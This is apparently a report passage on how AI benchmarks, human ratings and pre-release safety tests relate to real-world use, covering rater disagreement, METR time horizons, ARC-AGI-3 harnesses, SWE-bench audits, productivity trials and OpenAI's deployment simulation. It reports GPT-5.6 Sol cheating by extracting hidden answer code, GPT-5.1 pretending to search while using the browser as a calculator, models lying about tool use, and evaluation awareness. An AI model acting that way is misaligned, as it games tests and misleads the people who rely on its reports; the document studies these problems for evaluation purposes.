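One scale measured how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4. These ratings average 3, a score neither expert thought the replies deserved. The average doesn't help a developer decide whether chatbots must give the reminder.

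The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD, with average deviations of 0.598 and 0.461 points. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. The low reliability may also be partly due to the replies being similar in quality, since ratings were typically only about half a point from the three raters' average. Still, the dispute over AI's limits is hard to dismiss as noise.

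Many benchmarks keep only the label most raters chose instead of averaging the ratings. In the Arabic data, three native speakers judged each comment, and they split two to one on 34.1% of the comments. Among comments with a majority label of "sexist", about 43% had a dissenter. A majority-label benchmark treats these the same as unanimous cases and marks a model wrong if it agrees with the dissenter. Carelessness does not seem to explain the splits. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%, although all nine annotators in the study got at least 95% of the clear-cut check items right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise reports stable differences between annotators in a case study of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

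Majority labels also hid a difference between the models. Terra tended to flag harmless comments about gender, such as religious advice on modest dress, while the smaller trained models tended to miss implicit sexism. Their scores were close, but a platform worried about removing legitimate speech should not choose the same model as one worried about leaving abuse online. The choice of labels can also change rankings. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that in a 2023 competition on English and Spanish tweets, the team that came first against majority labels ranked only 14th to 16th when the organisers compared predictions with the full spread of labels.

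Claims that an AI system "agrees with humans" depend on whether it is compared with individual people or with their majority view. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models generally agree more closely with the majority vote of three human coders than with the coders individually. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human judges agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An automated grader's agreement with the most common human judgement on a two-way choice was 0.80 where three or four judges agreed and 0.755 where only two did.

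A reader needs to know how many people rated each item, how often they agreed, and how the ranking changes from one rater to another. If only one person rates each item, disagreement between raters can't be measured. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends that people who build evaluation datasets consider using more raters per item, even though human ratings are expensive.

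### Scoring rules

Even rounding can change the main result. The AI Safety Index lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The table's other overall grades are consistent with rounding down to the next letter grade. Rounding to the nearest grade instead would raise Anthropic to a B− and reduce the number of failing companies from three to one, even though no reviewer's opinion had changed.

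A more serious case comes from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers. In June it published three estimates of the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

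| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule for counting cheating would matter less with a simple pass rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds honestly in 50 runs, fails in 30 and cheats in 20. Its pass rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon can move much further because it comes from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so an estimate of 270 hours extends the curve far beyond them. Excluding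 the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

Of the three rules, the standard one best measures what Sol can do without cheating, but it may underrate Sol on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that finding a hidden answer is as useful as doing the work, but most real jobs have no hidden answer. Leaving out the runs where Sol cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done about as well in them as in comparable runs where it did not cheat.

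METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Transformer points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The higher estimates would put Sol ahead of both, unless the same rule change also raised those models' results.

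Publishers can show this disagreement by stating how they score doubtful runs, how many there were, and what the result would be under the main alternative scoring rules. METR's three estimates together are more useful than the 11.3-hour estimate would have been alone.

### Test set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test, and here it determines what the model can remember between moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long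 conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best result under its harness, and the two come from different effort settings. The gap is 35.9 points when both use maximum effort and 80.5 points when both use low effort. Reasoning effort changes scores a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so more computing does not explain the gap.

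ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI had argued for this second kind of test in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Turning on the two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and recommends that people comparing models use them too.

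OpenAI benefits from this recommendation, but it is right that a test that deletes a model's reasoning after every move is a poor guide to a product that keeps it. The Standard harness may be closer to the set-up of a firm that runs several developers' models through one generic interface. The most relevant score for a buyer is the one from the set-up that most resembles their own. Even that score only measures performance on closed puzzle games, which ARC Prize itself says do not represent the complexity of the real world.

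Comparing scores from different set-ups can also exaggerate progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

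Readers therefore need to see the harness, effort setting, available tools and cost beside each score, with some assurance that the models being compared were tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize has said that its leaderboard will report results from both harnesses, each clearly labeled.

### When an average is good enough

Anyone who has to choose one system needs a way to rank the candidates, and a page of separate results may not provide one. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe aggregation as "a form of concealment", but they accept that deployment decisions need an ordering and offer a weighted sum to produce it. Averaging also cancels out some chance error, which is partly why the average of three psychiatrists' ratings was more reliable than one psychiatrist's rating.

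An average is usually harmless when its components are similar, the mix is stable and the decision depends on the total.

An average always lies between its lowest and highest components, so a changing mix can move it only slightly when the components are similar. If every site scores between 84% and 86%, shifting work between sites cannot move the total by more than two points. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so averaging them over effort settings would lose little, but an average across the two harnesses would not describe either one.

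If the mix of cases stays the same, an average is useful for following change even when its components differ. If the company with the new customer-service system had kept its mix at 900 easy and 100 hard cases, the dashboard would have shown a rise from 86% to 89.7%. But an average can rise while a small group's results get worse, so a stable mix is enough only if the decision doesn't concern that group separately.

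The right figure depends on how it will be used. A manager staffing the team that repairs failed requests needs the unadjusted total. Failures rose from 140 per 1,000 requests under the old system to 301 under the new one, and the team must deal with all of them even though the new system is better. A manager deciding which system to keep needs the standardised figures. A regulator that requires a minimum standard for every group needs the result for the worst-served group.

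A publisher must calculate the components to know that they are similar, so it can often publish them with little extra work. It may need to compromise to protect confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, could publish the highest and lowest grade in each area without naming the reviewers who gave them.

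## Do high scores mean useful work in software and office jobs?

Scores are easy to compare with people's judgement in software, because a project's own developers can read a patch (a proposed change to the code) that has passed a benchmark's tests and decide whether they would use it. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. A score of 60% means that the model's patches passed the tests for 60% of the problems, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model can fix 60% of such problems in practice.

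### Would maintainers accept patches that pass the tests?

To find out, METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 problems, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, without being told whether a person or a model had written a patch, and could either accept it or request changes. The main analysis treated any patch that failed the automated tests as rejected, so the maintainers' verdicts counted only for patches that passed.

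The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of these decisions are a matter of taste, and the reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that usually run alongside a review. METR therefore treated 68% as the best result that any author could expect from these reviewers:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

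If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The automated grader passes all the human patches, so the automated scores stay the same. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards.

These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness with human work. Maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the patches that had passed, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR's summary, "roughly half", lies between the two.

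The adjustment is sensible, but it is based on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The published margin of error leaves out this uncertainty. Still, even 16 points would be a large gap, and reviewers rejecting nearly finished patches can't fully explain it. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half of what the automated grader gave them.

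Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that had passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, benchmark scores clearly rose but acceptance barely did, because many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for poor quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

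It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. The models' automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. On scikit-learn, maintainers' acceptance rose faster than the automated score. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether their larger gaps reflect strict reviewers or demanding projects.

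METR lists several limits. Each model had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about quality, so the results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and much stronger ones have come out since. On the other hand, the models benefited because the maintainers ignored missing tests, although a project would normally require tests.

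This was expert review, not a field outcome. The merges were hypothetical, the problems had already been fixed, and the maintainers would never have to look after the code they approved. A field study would record how long it took to get a finished patch into the project, or what went wrong after users received it. The maintainers' verdicts are still a more trusted judgement of some of the outputs the grader scored, and correcting a score statistically requires this kind of data.

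### When the benchmark itself is faulty

METR's calculation assumed that the automated tests never reject a patch that a maintainer would accept. To test this assumption, maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected good work.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, gives a much worse impression of the tests. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many patches that worked.

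That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The share might be higher, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's problems.

The two checks conflict less than they seem to. The audit deliberately picked problems that a strong model found hard, where faulty tests should be most common, and the 27 problems in the maintainer study were not a random sample either. If the tests do reject more good patches than that small check found, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that METR counted as rejected, and the 24-point gap is somewhat too wide. But the gap probably would not disappear, because it comes from patches that passed the tests and that maintainers then rejected.

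Contamination raises scores. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers have appeared in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized solution instead of working one out. OpenAI also found contamination in SWE-bench Verified. Because strict tests lower scores, nobody can tell from the final percentage which effect is larger.

OpenAI recommended that researchers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Within months it had audited that benchmark too, and it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the broken tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions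 from the projects' records of past changes.

An outsider reached a similar conclusion, which is useful because OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names that the original developers had chosen, which a model could match only by guessing or by having memorised them. The two estimates could both be right, since a task can be broken without being unsolvable.

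For these two benchmarks, reading the tasks would have been a quicker way to explain the disagreement with field results than looking for something unusual about the field, which is where people often start.

### Do developers work faster with AI?

A patch that needs some repair may still save its user time. To measure that, researchers have to watch people at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. They mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The result was the change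 in average completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI, so using it to write more lines of code or split one task into several could not improve the result.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. But according to the times they recorded themselves for each task, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had also predicted savings, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

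At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. But the trial was small, the developers knew their code unusually well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would also slow people down. As a measure of AI tools, the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed still matters for anyone who relies on user reports.

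In August 2025, the same organisation began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

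METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some of the keenest users refused to take part. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told the researchers that they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

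In a hypothetical example, a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. AI would cut the total time from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, the trial will find no saving.

The data had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some who used AI agents worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls the data very weak evidence of how much faster.

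Surveys do not exclude enthusiasts in this way, but they rely on workers' impressions of their own productivity, which the first trial found to be wrong. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated how much more *value* they produced, and the median answers to three versions of that question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The difference makes sense, because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might get an interactive data display in minutes instead of days without improving the project much.

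Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, which could mean they were more realistic or had become too sceptical. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. The researchers could examine public work by two of them and were confident that both had exaggerated.

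### More code, but how much more software?

Firms rarely run trials and instead count what their systems already record, often pull requests. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

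Not all of this came from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about the size of the gain. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on spending and had many new projects. The gain was only 12% in code from before 2022, which could be due to chance, compared with 44% in newer code. This may help explain why developers on old, mature projects did so badly in the 2025 trial.

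The target does not seem to have led people to inflate the number of pull requests, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole.

Merged pull requests doubled, but the target did not capture the changes in code review or spending. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Because volume also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end of the period. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer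 per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

It is harder to tell whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, as did the rate of quick follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but neither measure would detect slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain or faults that users discover much later.

The AI label alone does not explain the fall in human review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were just as likely to review those labelled as AI-written as those without the label. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in a much wider set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and typically about 8 percentage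 points fewer of those with such signs. But the difference vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

After a pull request is merged, the code must pass through further stages before anyone uses the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these stages. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the current year might have been using AI privately.

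| Stage | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

The same AI tools could therefore appear as a 180% increase in commits on one dashboard and a 30% increase in releases on another. That comparison slightly exaggerates the drop. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% increase in releases.

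Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review, test and release the code, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They express this with an *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, and estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simple version with equal weights (the weights are invented), x is the amount of code and h the human effort that follows, both set to 1 before AI:

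output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 21%, and no further increase in code can bring the total gain above 26%. The figures depend on the weights, but with an elasticity this low, speeding up an already fast stage adds very little to output.

Customers' use of new apps barely changed. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has mostly risen since 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may be slow to find them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which, and their data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

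Deployment has no single result. A benchmark score might predict how much code people write but predict releases or use poorly. Anyone comparing benchmark scores with deployment results has to decide first which stage matters.

### Do index rankings carry over to office tasks?

A company choosing a model for routine office work may look for the highest score on a general index. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested whether this is a good way to choose, using tasks such as finding information in text files, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI, built the benchmark, called the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI). The details of its 19 types of task change randomly so that models cannot memorise the answers. Roig tested most of the 35 model configurations on 4,560 items each.

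The comparison was with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten benchmarks. The same models came first and last in both, but some models in between ranked very differently.

| Model | Intelligence Index | KAMI tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 | 45 | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 30 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 73% |
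| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 (estimated) | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 11% |

Roig concludes that the index is not a useful guide to routine office tasks, but his results support the milder conclusion that a buyer could reasonably use it to make a shortlist of models to test. For the 24 models with scores on both the index and the tasks, the rank correlation is about 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B cause much of the disagreement, and without them the correlation is about 0.86. Removing these models after seeing the results is not a fair test of the index, and a buyer who rejected Haiku because of its score would have missed one of the best models for these tasks.

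KAMI is also a benchmark. Its tasks are closer to office work than exam questions are, but no employee relied on the answers, and the company that designed it has an interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate. The models tested were mostly small or medium-sized open models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact correlation may not hold for current systems.

One of its experiments tested how much success depends on the way a task is set up, which no model ranking can capture. On a database task, models succeeded on average in 19.6 of 30 attempts. Roig then gave one column a clearer name and told the models to inspect the database's structure first, and the average rose to 29.3. The second-weakest model went from 1 success to 26. Similar hints on a harder task had mixed effects, and in one set of runs the best model's success rate fell from 72% to 56%. A firm may therefore gain more from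 rewriting its instructions than from choosing a higher-ranked model, but it has to test the new wording on the model it plans to use.

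## Do safety tests before release predict how a model behaves in use?

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it helps with crimes, produces abusive content or deceives its users. The results are a poor guide to how often the model will do these things in use. Developers choose many of the prompts because models get them wrong. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (the safety document that accompanies the model), OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

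*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) shows how large the difference between safety tests before release and behavior in use can be. It reports how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT after its release in March 2026.

| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
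| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 did worse on violence than on sexual content in the test, but in use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violent content. The failure rate on the test was about 60 times the rate in use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no fixed correction can turn test results into rates of failure in use. For the same reason, a score of 33.6 on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index doesn't mean that a third of conversations will go wrong.

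### What a test score leaves out

How often a model misbehaves in use depends on what people ask it as well as on how it responds, just as the customer-service system's overall success rate depended on its mix of easy and hard cases. In another invented example, one request in 1,000 is hard. The old model fails on 10% of hard requests and 0.001% of ordinary ones, or about 11 times per 100,000 requests. The new model fails on 5% of hard requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones, or about 15 times per 100,000. On a test made up of hard prompts, the new model would fail half as often as the old one, but users would see more failures.

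Tests also cover only the failures somebody has thought of. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, and OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". Developers had no reason to test for this before they had seen it.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. This *evaluation awareness* can distort test scores, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

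### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by replaying real conversations with the new model. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
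3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions that an automated grader will follow for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

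Suppose a user asked for a spreadsheet formula and then complained that it did not work. The simulation would keep the conversation through the complaint, and the new model would write the next reply. The user never sees this reply, so the simulation can't show how the user would have reacted. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

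The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so the four releases allowed three rounds of forecasts. The team made the first two rounds retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Eleven of these concern harmful content, and the other nine mostly concern conduct such as inventing facts or lying about the use of tools.

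### How accurate were the forecasts?

The results for GPT-5.4 include both close forecasts and large misses. The figures below are flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
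| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The forecasts implied that the rates of five of the 20 behaviours would at least double or halve from GPT-5.2's rates in use. Three moved in the predicted direction, but fabricated facts and calculator hacking became more common, although the simulation had predicted a sharp fall in both.

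The most favourable results concern the direction of large changes. Across the three rounds of forecasts and nine kinds of harmful content, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7.

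Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so the results over all 27 cases are a better guide to what a developer could expect. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the challenging prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each method was right in 7 of 9 cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the success rate as 92% (12 of 13) without mentioning that it covers only large changes.

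The simulation also forecasts actual rates, which the challenging prompts were not designed to do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 7. Forecast and observed rates were strongly correlated on a logarithmic scale (0.91). But simply repeating the old rates would also produce much of that correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

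Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the assumption that rates would not change from GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not better overall (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Some of this contrast is inevitable, because assuming no change works best when little changes.

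The overall result also depends on a few common behaviours because of how the researchers scored the forecasts:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies checked and K is the number flagged. The loss is larger when the observed count is less likely under the forecast. Forecasting half the true rate adds about ten times as much to the loss for a behaviour that is ten times as common. The simulation had a higher loss than the no-change assumption overall, but it would have had a lower one if fabricated facts, the most common of the 20 behaviours, had been left out. The gap would have been much larger if the simulation had not done well on lying about tools.

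### Which forecasts came before the release?

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the team filed them in advance. According to the paper's appendix, the team filed its first forecasts on 6 March. The paper says this was before the release, but its other dates imply that GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March. The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, before any member had looked at the outcomes. After looking at them, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods.

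| Forecasts | Better than assuming no change? | Better than challenging prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Only the first set of forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and it did not clearly beat either alternative. The revised forecasts are still a reasonable test of the improved method, since the team finalized them without seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the results less favorable to the researchers' method, and Williams and colleagues say the final comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmation even though p is below 0.05.

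### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works, such as its tools. It can also fail because people start asking for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations after release:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (rate on old openings ÷ rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings ÷ actual rate)

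The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The second measures the error from the simulated environment, because the model and the conversations stay the same. In a hypothetical example, if the simulated rate is 12 on old openings and 10 on new ones, and the actual rate is 30, the change in conversations raises the forecast by a factor of 1.2 and the simulated environment lowers it by a factor of 3. The forecast is therefore too low by a factor of 2.5. The two errors partly cancel, as they sometimes did in the real data.

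For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. OpenAI calls the finding good news because engineering faults are easier to fix than changes in what people ask. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't score new ChatGPT forecasts made with the repaired software.

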